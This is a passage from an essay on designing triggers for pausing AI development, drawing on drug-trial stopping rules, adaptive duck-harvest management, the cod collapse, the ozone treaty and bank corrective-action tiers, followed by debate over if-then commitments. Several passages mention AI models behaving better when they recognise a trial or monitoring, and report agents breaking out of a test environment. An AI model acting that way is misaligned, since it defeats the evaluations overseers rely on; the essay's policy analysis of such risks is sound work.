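New drugs go through a kind of staged scaling. A phase 1 trial typically gives the drug to 20 to 100 people, mainly to find a safe dose. Phase 2 gives it to up to several hundred patients, to see whether it seems to work. Phase 3 compares it with a placebo or an existing treatment in several hundred to a few thousand patients. After approval, the company keeps looking for rarer side effects among the much larger number of people who take the drug.

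Each step can reveal harms that the previous one couldn't. A side effect that affects one patient in 1,000 has about a 10% chance of appearing at least once among 100 patients and a 95% chance among 3,000. The small early phases also limit how many people a harmful drug can hurt.

The FDA can block a trial before the first person takes an experimental drug, whereas most rules for AI start only at release.

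### Looking at the results before the end

An outside committee of experts often reviews the results of large trials as they come in. FDA's *Establishment and Operation of Clinical Trial Data Monitoring Committees* (2006) traces the idea to a 1967 recommendation to the US National Institutes of Health, based on the concern that people who design and run a trial may not be able to judge its early results objectively. The committee only advises the company, much like the evaluators now embedded in AI companies. But while AI companies usually see every test result immediately, a drug company often doesn't see the comparison between treated and untreated patients until the trial ends, so nobody can suspect it of changing the trial to get a better answer.

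Early looks at a trial add false positives, as repeated tests of an AI model do. According to *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, a trial that applies the usual 5% test at four evenly spaced points has a 13% chance of finding a difference between two identical treatments. With ten looks the chance is 19%. (Ten independent tests would give 40%, but each look at a trial includes all the earlier patients.)

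Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming published the best-known remedy in 1979. It uses the z-score, the difference between the two groups divided by its standard error. A trial with one final test needs a z-score of 1.96. The third column below gives the cut-offs for a trial with four looks, from *Statistical considerations for stopping systemic lupus erythematosus clinical trials earlier* (Lew, Liang and Doros, 2015). The cut-offs follow the formula 2.024 × √(4/k), where k is the look number.

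| Look | Share of patients | z-score needed to stop | Chance of such a result if the drug does nothing | Size of effect needed, compared with the last look |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 4.048 | 0.005% | 4 times |
| 2 | 50% | 2.862 | 0.4% | 2 times |
| 3 | 75% | 2.337 | 1.9% | 1.3 times |
| 4 | 100% | 2.024 | 4.3% | The same |

The rule requires the same accumulated difference at every analysis of the data. After a quarter of the patients, the average benefit per patient therefore has to be four times as large as the one required at the end. The overall chance of a false positive stays at 5%, and a trial that would have needed 1,000 patients with a single final analysis needs at most 1,024.

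A strict early cut-off can also delay access to an effective treatment. *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials* (Ciolino, Kaizer and Bonner, 2023) describes a Brazilian trial of removing blood clots mechanically after a stroke, which planned to enrol 690 patients and used a more lenient rule than O'Brien-Fleming. When the first 174 patients had completed three months of follow-up, the treated patients had 2.24 times the odds of a better outcome, and the trial stopped. That result corresponds to a z-score of about 2.9, so the O'Brien-Fleming rule would have kept the trial going, and more patients would have missed out on the treatment. The estimate hardly changed (2.28) once all 221 enrolled patients were counted.

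The choice of rule can also decide whether a trial continues. *Adaptive designs in randomized clinical trials* reanalyses a finished trial of a blood cancer treatment. At the second look at the data, an O'Brien-Fleming rule would have let the trial continue, while Stuart Pocock's rule, which is less strict early on, would have stopped it as futile. A company that picked its rule after seeing the data could pick the one that gave the result it wanted, which is a good reason for AI developers to publish their rules for combining test results before they see the results.

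Futility rules deal with ambiguous evidence by stopping a trial when more patients would be very unlikely to change the answer. A trial of intensive blood sugar control after a stroke stopped for futility after enrolling 1,151 of its planned 1,400 patients, with good outcomes in 20.5% of the intensive-control group and 21.6% of the others. Even without such a rule, a trial ends with a final analysis, and if the result falls short, the company hasn't shown that the drug works and normally doesn't get approval. Anthropic's assessment of biological risk had no final analysis, so it could stay ambiguous indefinitely.

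The threshold for stopping a trial because of harm is usually lower than for stopping because of benefit, according to the law firm King & Spalding's account of draft FDA guidance from 2024. The O'Brien-Fleming rule guards against claiming a benefit too soon, so it suits an AI developer's claim that a model is safe enough to release. It would be a bad rule for triggering a pause, because only overwhelming evidence would meet its threshold early on, when a warning is most useful.

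### Approving first and checking later

Since 1992 the FDA has also had a reversible option called accelerated approval. The agency can approve a drug for a serious condition based on a substitute measure, such as tumour shrinkage instead of longer survival. The company then has to run a confirmatory trial, and the FDA can withdraw approval if the trial fails.

Patients get these drugs about three years sooner, according to Healio's *Confirmatory study delay after FDA accelerated approval should be ‘cautionary sign’* (2025), and 15–20% of the approvals end in withdrawal after confirmatory trials show no benefit. Suppose that 20% of the drugs don't work and that a year on a useless drug does as much harm as a year on a good one does good. Early approval then gains 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 years of benefit per drug and loses 0.2 years for every year that a useless drug stays on the market. It breaks even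 if useless drugs stay for 12 years. If a bad drug does four times as much harm, the limit drops to three years. (The true share of useless drugs could be higher, since some confirmatory trials never finish.)

The FDA approved Makena in February 2011 to prevent premature birth in women who had already had one, and the drug stayed on the market for 12 years. The first trial had found fewer births before 37 weeks, but it wasn't designed to show whether the babies were healthier. In 2019, the confirmatory trial, with nearly four times as many women, found no reduction in premature births and no benefit to the babies.

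Witten (2023), in *Presiding Officer’s Written Report Summarizing Public Hearing*, sets out what happened after the FDA's drug centre moved to withdraw Makena.

| Stage | Dates | Days |
|---|---|---|
| From the proposal to withdraw until the FDA granted a hearing | 5 October 2020 to 18 August 2021 | 317 |
| From that decision until the hearing | 18 August 2021 to 17 October 2022 | 425 |
| From the start of the hearing until withdrawal | 17 October 2022 to 6 April 2023 | 171 |

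The hearing lasted three days. The manufacturer, Covis, agreed that the trial hadn't confirmed a benefit to babies. But it argued that the women in the trial had been at lower risk than those in the first trial, and it pointed to a subgroup of 87 women who seemed to benefit. The FDA's drug centre replied that Covis had found this effect only by searching the data afterwards. The advisory committee voted 15–0 that the trial hadn't verified a benefit and 14–1 against leaving the drug on sale while Covis ran another trial.

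Several committee members stressed that nobody had proved Makena ineffective. One said the evidence was back where it had been before anyone studied the drug. The FDA could still withdraw Makena because the law let it act on the company's failure to show that the drug worked, without proof that it didn't.

Covis also claimed that a new trial would be easier if Makena stayed on the market. But the committee's patient representative said that if the drug was on sale and a trial might give her a placebo, she would find a way to get the drug. Another member thought withdrawal would make recruitment extraordinarily difficult. Both worries suggest starting the confirmatory study before general release, while there are still people who haven't used the product.

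### Overdue trials and the reform of 2022

Makena was an extreme case of a common problem. HHS OIG, the US health department's inspector general, counted 278 accelerated approvals up to the end of 2021. Of these, 104 had incomplete confirmatory trials, 35 of which were past their planned completion date. AJMC (2025) reports that Medicare and Medicaid, the main US public health insurance programmes, spent more than $18 billion from 2018 to 2021 on drugs with overdue trials. BioPharma Dive lists changes in standard treatment and in drug ownership among the main causes of delay. Makena also changed owners during its dispute, when Covis bought the company that owned it.

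The inspector general later reviewed 24 accelerated approvals and had concerns about three. The FDA had approved all three despite objections from its own reviewers or advisers. Two are now off the market, and the confirmatory trial for the third is late, according to HHS OIG.

In December 2022 Congress let the FDA require that a confirmatory trial be under way before approving a drug. Companies must now report on their trials' progress every six months, and the withdrawal procedure is clearer. The new procedure didn't apply to Makena, because its case had already begun. Researchers quoted by HCPLive said companies had faced few consequences for delays, and that it would take time to see whether the reform was enough. One sign that withdrawal can work is a report by IntuitionLabs, a commercial blog and so a weak source, that the cancer drug Tazverik lost two of its approved uses in June 2026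 after its confirmatory trial raised a safety concern.

An American accelerated approval still doesn't expire if the trial is late or fails. By law the FDA "may" withdraw it, so officials have to decide to start proceedings, and the company can keep selling the drug until the FDA wins. In Makena's case, the FDA had to start the process even though the company had the burden of proof. The European Union gives its equivalent approvals for one year at a time, so a company has to apply for renewal with its latest evidence.

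Permission to use an AI model could work the same way. A developer might get six months' permission to use a new model for research inside the company. The permission would lapse unless an outside evaluator confirmed by then that the developer had run the agreed tests and the model had passed. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for urgent alerts already works this way on a small scale.

Like the rule-out standard, this kind of default is better suited to closer monitoring than to a halt to all training. If a lapse would stop training, the evaluators need enough staff to finish their evaluations on time.

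### Proposals for AI

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, called for an FDA-like system for weighing the risks and benefits of AI before large-scale deployment at a congressional hearing in 2023. Such proposals are called approval regulation, because a developer can't go ahead until a regulator agrees.

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) applies the comparison with medicines regulation to foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind most current AI products. It draws on the FDA's practice of approving a test's protocol before the developer runs the test. Doing the same for AI would make it harder for a company to interpret a vague threshold in its own favour. The report also points out that risk depends on the model and on where people use it, how skilled they are and whether they can opt out.

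*Certified Safe* (2024) argues for introducing approval regulation of the most advanced models in stages. It lists three urgent steps to make effective regulation possible within a few years, and four more that should be well advanced before regulators require approval for frontier models. The AI Now Institute identifies four obstacles: defining the market, giving regulators enough power, surviving legal challenges and keeping the industry from capturing the regulator.

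Approval regulation also solves part of the problem that undermined Anthropic's promise to pause. When the FDA withdrew Makena, it also withdrew all eight generic versions, so no American competitor could take over the sales (FDA, 2023). A regulator that stopped one AI company from doing a risky type of training could apply the same rule to its domestic rivals. It couldn't stop a foreign company's training, but it could keep that company's products out of the country.

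### Where the comparison fails

Drug trials have control groups. Researchers can do something similar for some AI risks, as the novice laboratory trial did for biology, but they can't give some worlds a powerful misaligned system and compare them with the rest. They have to infer the risk of losing control from smaller failures. Phase 3 evidence is convincing largely because a drug acts the same way after approval. Researchers can't assume this about a misaligned model, because it might recognise a trial and behave better until it ends.

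Harm from a drug is mostly limited to the people who take it (and sometimes their children), so a small trial puts few people at risk. But a single AI model under test can harm outsiders, as Hugging Face and Australia's Medicare agency found. The first stage of an AI trial therefore needs containment as well as a small number of users. The FDA can end most use of a drug by withdrawing it, though Covis warned that specialist pharmacies might go on making their own versions of Makena. Published model weights would pose the same problem on a much larger scale.

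The biggest practical difference between medicines and AI models is how quickly they are replaced. Makena's makers sold the same drug for 12 years, whereas OpenAI replaced Astra's first version within about 11 weeks. Few people might still be using a model by the time a confirmatory study of it is finished.

The FDA has faced a milder version of this problem with medical devices that contain AI. It responded with the predetermined change control plan, described in guidance that it issued in December 2024 and reissued in August 2025. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, how it will develop and test them, and what effect they should have (Vecchione, *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*). If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application (Ropes & Gray, 2024).

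A frontier developer could agree a similar plan with a regulator. It might cover new filters, minor further training and wider customer access, with a test that the new version must pass for each. Anything outside the plan, such as a larger training run or new tools for the model, would need a fresh review. The regulator could then concentrate on the riskiest changes without holding up every update.

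The plan works for a medical device because the manufacturer can predict fairly well what a change will do. More training may make a system that reads X-rays slightly better or worse at reading them. But developers of frontier models often discover new abilities only after training, and even a small update can change how a model behaves in settings nobody tested. A plan for such a model would also need a rule that suspends permission for further changes if a version gains an ability or behaviour the plan didn't predict, until the regulator has looked at it.

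## What environmental and banking rules show about triggers

Medicines regulators mostly judge one product at a time, whereas environmental and banking regulators have to keep their rules sensible for decades while fish stocks, pollution science or banks' finances change. Some of them decide in advance how a rule will change, and their record shows which triggers get officials to act in time.

### Rules that expect to change

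McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010), in *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, call a policy "planned adaptation" if regulators commit in advance to reopening it and make a systematic effort to gather new evidence for the review. They looked for examples among 32 American initiatives for reviewing rules, and only five qualified. They excluded more than half because it wasn't clear that anyone had carried them out, or because they hadn't changed anything substantial. Six of the excluded initiatives were promises to review rules every two, three or five years, and McCray and colleagues couldn't confirm that any agency had kept one.

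Other initiatives changed rules or gathered evidence, but not both. The national road safety agency published a series of studies of its past rules, but its staff knew of no study that had led to a revision. Bennear and Wiener (2021) note in *Institutional Roles and Goals for Retrospective Regulatory Analysis* that every president since the 1970s has called for such reviews and that progress has been slow. They blame this partly on a mismatch between what the reviews are for and who has to do them.

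A rule can adapt on a schedule or in response to an event or an indicator. American air quality standards adapt on a schedule, because Congress requires the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to review its health standards for six pollutants every five years. The agency has often been late, and it began several reviews only after lawsuits and court orders. Still, the reviews have tightened some standards and relaxed others. They also changed which particles the agency measures. It first limited all airborne particles, then those under 10 micrometres, and later those under 2.5, as studies showed that the small ones do the most harm. Because a review was coming, Congress paid for a ten-year research programme on the questions the review would have to answer.

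Air safety adapts in response to events. The National Transportation Safety Board keeps teams ready to investigate every civil aviation accident, and the authorities have adopted more than 80% of its 10,000-plus recommendations. Scheduled reviews happen even when nobody has noticed a problem, but the next one may be years away. An event or indicator can trigger a review much sooner, if someone has chosen the right thing to monitor.

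### Setting the duck season

In the 1970s the ecologist C. S. Holling and colleagues including Carl Walters proposed adaptive management, which treats each decision about a natural resource as an experiment. Managers predict what will happen, act, measure the result and revise their beliefs. The United States has used this approach to set its duck-hunting rules since 1995.

Biologists had long disagreed about whether hunting adds to the number of ducks that die each year or mostly kills ducks that would have died anyway. Strict limits are worthwhile if hunting adds to the deaths, and otherwise they spoil the season and save few ducks. This is a sign flip, and managers no longer have to settle the argument before they act. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Adaptive Harvest Management* (2024) describes the method:

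1. Managers agree on a few packages of rules, from a closed season to a liberal one.
2. They write down competing models of the duck population and give each a weight, meaning the probability that it is right.
3. They agree on an objective, which for mallards is the largest harvest that the population can sustain over the long term.
4. They calculate the best package for each possible combination of duck numbers, breeding ponds and weights.
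5. After the next count, they raise the weights of the models that predicted it well and lower the others.

Suppose two models start with equal weights, one predicting 7 million ducks and the other 8 million. The count is 7.2 million, with a typical error of half a million. That result is about 3.3 times as likely under the first model, so its weight rises from 50% to 77%.

The calculation produces a table that anyone can look up before the season. The rows below apply to the central United States in 2025, with about 5.25 million ponds and a liberal season the year before. The last column gives the limits for the Mississippi Flyway, one of four regions that follow the birds' migration routes.

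| Mallards (millions) | Package | Season length and daily limit |
|---|---|---|
| 3.75 or fewer | Closed | No hunting |
| 4 to 4.75 | Restrictive | 30 days, 3 ducks |
| 5 | Moderate | 45 days, 6 ducks |
| 5.25 or more | Liberal | 60 days, 6 ducks |

The 2024 survey found 6.61 million mallards and 5.16 million ponds, so the season was liberal.

Even here, officials have had to renegotiate a threshold. In 2003, at the request of the regional councils that represent the states, the agency ruled out closing the season while there were at least 5.5 million mallards. Five years later it stopped counting Alaska's mallards as part of this population. Subtracting them would have lowered the threshold to 5.25 million, but in simulations this made closures 70% more frequent. Officials settled on 4.75 million, which kept the expected results the same as before. The correction was reasonable, but it relied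 on years of data under both definitions. AI developers replace their tests much more often and seldom have such data for converting old thresholds into new ones.

The stricter packages are also largely untested. Every season for these mallards from 1998 to 2023 was liberal, so the agency's estimates of how a moderate or restrictive season would affect them still depend on its earlier assumptions. The 2026 survey put mallards at a 33-year low (Split Reed, *Mallard Population Estimate Hits 33-Year Low*, 2026). But Ducks Unlimited, a conservation group with many hunters among its members, expects liberal seasons again in 2027–28 in its *Waterfowl Season Outlook*, because the data suggest that drought and lost wetlands matter far more than hunting.

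If drought is the cause, a closed season would bring back few ducks, so the method correctly takes into account whether closing the season would help, and not only whether duck numbers have fallen. This trigger could look as if it never fires, but others in the system do. Blue-winged teal were 22% below their long-term average in the 2026 survey, and HuntingLife reports that the agency is expected to recommend only nine days for the 2027 special early teal season under its guidelines.

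Until this year, U.S. federal rules for hunting migratory birds expired after each season. The Fish and Wildlife Service had to publish at least four documents to replace them, and finished on average a week before hunting began. Under its *Process for Authorizing Seasonal Migratory Game Bird Hunting* (2026), the agency will still assess the birds every year but will issue limits for three years at a time, and revise them sooner if its calculations show a need for change. The first set is to cover the seasons from 2026–27 to 2028–29, according to MyChesCo's *Interior Streamlines Federal Migratory Bird Hunting Rules*. This saves a lot of paperwork, but if officials do nothing during the three years, hunting now continues, whereas before there would have been none.

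### Cod and the wrong indicator

In July 1992 Canada closed its northern cod fishery, off Newfoundland and Labrador, after the stock collapsed. Some 30,000 people lost their work.

Officials had two main indicators of the cod stock, and they gave conflicting results. Research vessels sampled the whole area every year. Commercial trawlers reported their catch per hour of fishing, which stayed high because the remaining cod gathered in dense shoals and crews were getting better at finding them. Scientists gave the trawlers' figures a lot of weight for much of the 1980s and overestimated the stock. Meanwhile, inshore fishers in small boats complained that their catches were falling.

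A new assessment in 1989 showed far fewer fish. The government's target for sustainable fishing implied a catch of about 125,000 tonnes, but ministers, worried about jobs, allowed 235,000. No rule obliged them to follow the target, and the remaining uncertainty made a gradual reduction easy to defend. Ministers expected the 1992 closure to last two years, but Canada didn't formally end it until 2024.

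AI developers could make the trawlers' mistake with their own test scores. A company that gets better every year at training models to pass its tests will see good results whether or not the underlying problem is shrinking. If its scores improve while outside researchers or customers report more trouble, the disagreement is a reason to investigate further, and averaging the two would hide it.

### Adjusting the ozone treaty

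The Montreal Protocol of 1987 at first required countries only to halve their production and use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. It also made the limits easy to correct later. Expert panels report to the member countries at least every four years, and members can then adjust the limits on any chemical the treaty already covers. If they try and fail to reach consensus, a two-thirds majority is enough, as long as it includes most of the developing countries voting and most of the others. An adjustment binds every member after about six months without further ratification, but adding a new chemical takes an amendment that each country has to ratify.

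Members soon used this procedure. In 1990 they agreed to phase out the main CFCs by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996 for developed countries. McCray and colleagues list the protocol among the international agreements with planned adaptation.

An AI treaty could borrow the two-speed procedure. Members might change a computing threshold by vote but need full ratification to regulate a new kind of activity. The faster route matters because better algorithms make any fixed threshold obsolete. The politics would be harder to copy. Chemical companies were already developing substitutes for CFCs, so an earlier phase-out date was fairly cheap, but no one has a substitute for more capable AI.

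### Triggers that only call a meeting

The American law professors J. B. Ruhl and Robert Fischman studied how adaptive management fared in court and found that agencies often practised a diluted version, making vague promises to monitor and adjust later. This lets an agency approve a project today and leave the hard decisions to its own future discretion.

In 2007, a judge in California rejected a federal plan to protect delta smelt, a small endangered fish, from the pumps that supply water to farms and cities and were killing it. The plan had numerical triggers, but when one fired, a group of experts only met to consider what to recommend, and nobody had to reduce the pumping. The judge rejected the plan because it contained no definite, enforceable standard. He accepted that the agency could use adaptive management, but required reasonable certainty that the fish would be protected.

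Many AI commitments would fail the same test. Like the smelt plan, Anthropic's statement that it would "strongly consider" pausing in some circumstances requires only a discussion.

### Required responses for failing banks

American bank regulators once had similar discretion. In 1991 GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, looked at 72 cases in which regulators had found unsafe banking practices. It concluded that the regulators should have acted more forcefully in 37. Regulators generally preferred to cooperate with the banks, even when a bank had left a known problem uncorrected or repeatedly broken the rules. Banks improved more when regulators used stronger measures.

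Congress responded the same year with "prompt corrective action", under which a bank's capital determines what regulators must do. Capital is roughly a bank's assets minus its debts, so it is how much the bank can lose before its creditors lose money. The table is simplified, because the rules also use ratios that count risky assets more heavily.

| Tier | Capital as a share of assets | Consequence |
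|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 5% or more | None |
| Adequately capitalised | 4% to 5% | The bank needs permission to take deposits through brokers |
| Undercapitalised | Below 4% | It must submit a plan to restore its capital, and can't grow or open branches freely |
| Significantly undercapitalised | Below 3% | Regulators must go further, for example by making it sell shares or replace its managers |
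| Critically undercapitalised | 2% or less, on a stricter measure | Regulators must normally take it over within 90 days |

Few AI commitments come close to the banking rules, which set numerical thresholds and require a response at each one. The responses get harsher in steps, and the last has a deadline. Regulators can delay a takeover only if they document why another course would be better.

For years the system seemed to work. The number of banks in the bottom three tiers fell from 1,235 in 1992 to 14 in 2005, although GAO gave part of the credit to a strong economy. But after the financial crisis, GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011) counted more than 300 bank failures since 2007, which cost the deposit insurance fund almost $60 billion. American Banker's *GAO*, a news report on this audit, says the failures of banks that had gone through prompt corrective action were not much less costly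 than the others.

The system's weakness was that it used capital as its indicator, and capital usually falls only after bad loans, weak earnings and poor management have shown up. By the time capital is low, it may be too late to save the bank. Capital falls only when a bank records a loss, and its managers have some control over when that happens. A bank with assets of 100, capital of 6 and loans that will eventually lose 8 is already insolvent, yet it is in the top tier. GAO called capital a lagging indicator in 1991, before the system existed, and again in 2007.

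CLMR's *Government Accountability Office Reports On Prompt Corrective Action Framework* summarises three options from the 2011 audit. Regulators could account for how risky each bank is, raise the required ratios, or add another trigger.

The failure of Silicon Valley Bank on 10 March 2023 suggests that raising the ratios would not have been enough. The bank was officially well capitalised, with a ratio of about 8% at the end of 2022. But it had bought long-term bonds that lost value when interest rates rose. It had about $15 billion in unrecorded losses on bonds it intended to keep until they matured, nearly as much as its entire capital. Once depositors noticed, they withdrew $42 billion in one day. Regulators would have had to raise the top tier's requirement from 5% to above 8% to catch the bank, and would have caught many sound banks too. A trigger based on the market value of the bonds,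 or on the share of uninsured deposits, would have fired much earlier.

When the bank failed, supervisors had 31 open findings against it and its parent company, but no number of findings automatically led to a restriction.

### A buffer to build up and release

Since the crisis, bank regulators have also had a measure that they are supposed to reverse, the countercyclical capital buffer. Banks must build up this extra capital when lending is growing dangerously fast, and regulators release it when trouble comes so that banks can absorb losses and keep lending. The international rules allow a buffer of up to 2.5% of a bank's risk-weighted assets. Banks normally get up to a year to meet an increase, while a release takes effect at once.

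The usual guide for setting the buffer is the credit-to-GDP gap, which measures how far the ratio of private debt to GDP is above its long-run trend. The suggested buffer is zero up to a gap of 2 percentage points, then rises linearly to 2.5% at a gap of 10 points. A gap of 6 points therefore gives a buffer of 1.25%.

Regulators have to estimate the trend without knowing what comes next. If debt keeps rising for years, a statistician looking back will see a higher trend and a smaller gap than officials saw at the time. *The unreliability of credit-to-GDP ratio gaps in real-time* (Edge and Meisenzahl, 2011) found that later revisions to the American gap were as large as the gap itself. Most of the change came from re-estimating the trend, so better data on debt wouldn't have helped much. The paper warned that regulators could wrongly restrict a large volume of lending.

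The gap can still be a useful trigger if it tends to be high before crises, even when it is later revised by a large amount. It gave advance warning of past crises in Britain. The revisions matter most for judging whether debt really was excessive. Judging the gap as a trigger requires knowing how often the figure available at the time was high before crises and how often in calm years.

Economists who study early warnings compare indicators in this way, with a loss function:

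loss = θ × (share of crises missed) + (1 - θ) × (share of calm years with a false alarm)

θ is a number between 0 and 1 that represents how much the regulator minds missing a crisis. Suppose researchers have 200 years of data from various countries, of which 20 came shortly before a crisis and 180 were calm. (These numbers are invented.) With a low threshold, the indicator fires in 16 of the 20 and in 72 of the 180. With a high one, it fires in 8 and 9. If θ is 0.5, the low threshold has a loss of 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.30, and the high one 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.325.

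| θ | Loss, low threshold | Loss, high threshold | Loss from the better of always or never acting | False alarms as bad as one miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.34 | 0.215 | 0.30 | About 4 |
| 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.325 | 0.50 | 9 |
| 0.7 | 0.26 | 0.435 | 0.30 | 21 |

Because calm years are nine times as common in these data, a θ of 0.5 treats one missed warning as being as bad as nine false alarms. The loss function leads to the same choice as the decision threshold discussed earlier, as long as the regulator accounts for those frequencies when choosing θ.

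A regulator that gives heavy weight to missed crises gains little from the indicator. At θ = 0.7, the low threshold is only slightly better than requiring the buffer all the time (0.26 against 0.30), and the high threshold is much worse. Britain has moved towards a standing buffer. The Bank of England cut the requirement from 1% to zero in March 2020, when the pandemic hit, and has since raised it to 2%, which it treats as the normal level. It therefore has a buffer to release even if the next crisis comes without warning.

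AI companies could treat their lead over rivals in a similar way, building it up in calm periods and using it to pause when a trigger fires. Safeguards would have to work in the opposite direction. Bank regulators relax the buffer requirement as soon as harm arrives, because banks that are short of capital lend less and deepen the crisis. An AI developer should be quick to tighten safeguards after an alarm and slow to relax them.

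### Which parts carry over to AI

The International Risk Governance Council's *Planning Adaptive Risk Regulation* (2018), the report of a conference it held in 2016, covers self-driving cars, synthetic biology and precision medicine. Advanced AI has the same mixture of high stakes and fast-changing evidence. The duck managers' method suits the dispute about alignment difficulty particularly well. Before a company trains its next model, optimists and pessimists could each write down what they expect to see.

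Suppose the company has trained 10 kinds of misbehaviour out of its current model. In the easy world each has a 10% chance of coming back in the next model, and in the hard world a 40% chance. The probability of the hard world starts at 0.3, as in the running example. If one kind comes back, that probability falls to about 4%. If two come back it is 21%, and if three do it is 62%, well above the 1/3 at which a pause becomes worthwhile. So the two camps could agree in advance to pause if three come back. The calculation assumes that the 10 outcomes are independent and that the model doesn't hide any of them. The second assumption may fail because a misaligned model, unlike ducks in a population survey, might behave differently when it is being monitored.

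The division of roles also applies to AI. In all five programmes that McCray and colleagues identified, the people who assess the evidence are separate from those who decide whether to change the rule. The transportation safety board became fully independent in 1975, after cargo doors on DC-10 aircraft had failed in flight and critics charged that the manufacturer, the aviation regulator and the White House had resisted its recommendations. Congress or another outside body, not the agency in charge, generally pushed for this separation, so it is less surprising that AI companies haven't created strong versions of it for themselves.

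AI regulators could use prompt corrective action as a model for tiers, required responses and deadlines. They should be wary of relying on a single indicator that the company itself calculates. Findings by outside evaluators could be triggers by themselves. For example, a serious finding still unresolved after 60 days could bar a company from starting a larger training run.

The timetables in environmental rules don't carry over to AI. If AI capability doubles every four months, it will double 12 times between the ozone panels' four-yearly reports and 15 times between five-yearly air quality reviews. Duck managers decide once a year, and now do so before they have seen the spring count. Simulations suggest this makes little difference, because duck numbers seldom change very fast, but an AI trigger with the same lag could miss three doublings.

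AI regulators will also have much less experience to learn from. Wildlife managers have decades of duck counts, and economists can compare many banking crises. It took more than 300 bank failures to show that prompt corrective action did little once capital had already fallen, and the insurance fund could absorb those losses. Regulators can't calibrate a trigger for losing control of AI by learning from repeated failures.

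## The critics: endless deferral and the one-way ratchet

Bank and wildlife regulators can learn from a trigger that fails, but nobody can safely learn about losing control of AI that way. A conditional strategy therefore relies partly on people to act when the trigger fires and to end the response when the danger has passed. Some critics expect developers to move the trigger whenever AI gets close to it, so that the response never comes. Others expect a response based on weak evidence to become permanent.

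### Conditions from 2020

A short forum post, *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, proposes that developers act as if they had written their if-then commitments a few years ago. It imagines a 2020 commitment to pause if an AI system showed what looked like deceptive or misaligned behaviour, broke out of containment in a toy example, or had some ability to act as an agent. The post argues that AI has now done or nearly done all of these things, so companies should pause at least until safety researchers agree on the right safeguards and the companies have put them in place.

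On this view, which applies the rule-out standard to pauses, a developer should pause when a system looks potentially dangerous, so it doesn't matter much whether AI has strictly met each condition.

Events have strengthened the argument. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of a real test environment, which is much worse than a toy example. In 2024 Holden Karnofsky wrote in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* that even the most powerful models weren't yet capable enough to pose catastrophic risks. Two years later OpenAI rated Astra's cyber capabilities as Critical. There were reasons to continue at each step, but someone who had seen the whole path in advance might have refused to start.

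But nobody made this promise in 2020, and it is easy to pick conditions after seeing which ones AI has met. Some conditions also reveal more about alignment than others. AI systems would become agents whether alignment was easy or hard, so that condition is no evidence either way. Apparent deception is more informative. Suppose the signs on the list would have appeared by now in 90% of worlds where alignment is hard and 60% of worlds where it is easy. In the running example, seeing them raises the probability that alignment is hard from 30% to 39%, and a pause is worth +1.7. If they would have appeared in 80% of the easy worlds instead, they are too weak as evidence to justify a pause.

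The conditions that companies wrote are a better test. Anthropic dropped its threshold for automating an entry-level researcher's work two weeks after saying that this capability was becoming harder to rule out. This is what these critics predict. A developer can have a good reason to drop a condition, such as learning that the sign is equally common when alignment is easy. But Anthropic's reasons for the rewrite were mostly competition, politics and the difficulty of measuring risk, and it hadn't learned that automated research was harmless.

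### Why not wait and pause later?

In their draft treaty, Scher and colleagues argue that waiting makes a later halt progressively harder. As chips spread, inspectors have more of them to find. Large secret state-run AI facilities probably don't exist yet, but governments may build them once they understand what superintelligence would mean. A model that can automate AI research could also find algorithms efficient enough to make up for limits on hardware.

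Scher and colleagues also doubt that a short pause would be enough. A five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, but nobody knows how much work alignment needs, so they would prepare for a long halt that leaders could end early. One objection is that AI could do the alignment research and shorten the wait. They reply that early systems may not be able to solve the problem, while more capable ones would be more dangerous to build. Developers would also need to be confident that the systems doing the research were aligned, or that people could get useful work out of them even if they weren't.

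Supporters of conditional pauses argued in 2023 that developers could leave a wide safety margin and that researchers would learn more from stronger models. They also expected people to become more willing to pause as the evidence got clearer, which has happened to some extent. *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios*, a forum post from 2026, quotes Sam Altman as saying after the Hugging Face incident that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development".

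Willingness to act isn't enough without a law that allows it. Transformer, which supports if-then commitments, warns that if legislators start work only once a model has crossed a tripwire, a law might take another 24 months. If capability doubles every four months, it would grow 64-fold in that time. The article therefore proposes that governments require companies to make and keep such commitments now, but leave the details to guidance until the science improves. It also suggests asking people who demand "evidence-based" policy what evidence would make them act, since those who can't name any may simply oppose regulation.

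### The argument over 2023

Oliver Habryka complained that conditional plans had absorbed much of the AI safety field's effort, which led to a long exchange with Karnofsky. Karnofsky argued that a global pause in 2023 would have been worse than one at the point where Anthropic's original policy implied the company should stop. With a 2023 pause, he said, researchers would have lost many chances to do useful alignment work and the world would have learned less, while the risk of catastrophe would hardly have fallen.

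Habryka replied that he hadn't been asking for a sudden pause. He thought a short one would have been useful mainly because it would have made later ones more likely. His ideal time to halt was at about the capability level he expected in early 2027, so he agreed with Karnofsky that 2023 was too early for a one-off pause. But because no global pause was close, he thought people should now try to stop as soon as possible.

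In 2023 he wanted regulation that slowed companies from the start, such as liability for harm, taxes on chips, compulsory audits or limits on new data centres. He would judge these measures by how much they slowed AI now and how much easier they made it to slow it later. He also said that nobody had worked out how to connect capability test results to a law. Karnofsky pointed to California's transparency law and the EU's Code of Practice, both of which borrow from the companies' safety policies, and said that attempts to slow AI directly had achieved almost nothing.

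They also disagreed about how much effort had gone into the conditional approach. Habryka first claimed that it had guided most safety work at Anthropic, then cut his estimate to 15–20% after Karnofsky objected. The lower figure weakens the charge that conditional plans crowded out everything else, though it is weak evidence of how advocates spent their time with politicians.

Events since then support both of them a little. New York's pause on permits for the largest data centres is the sort of direct limit Habryka had in mind. But the EU's AI Act, which he also counts as direct regulation because it imposes duties without waiting for a dangerous capability, is taking effect more slowly than planned.

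### Measures that outlive an emergency

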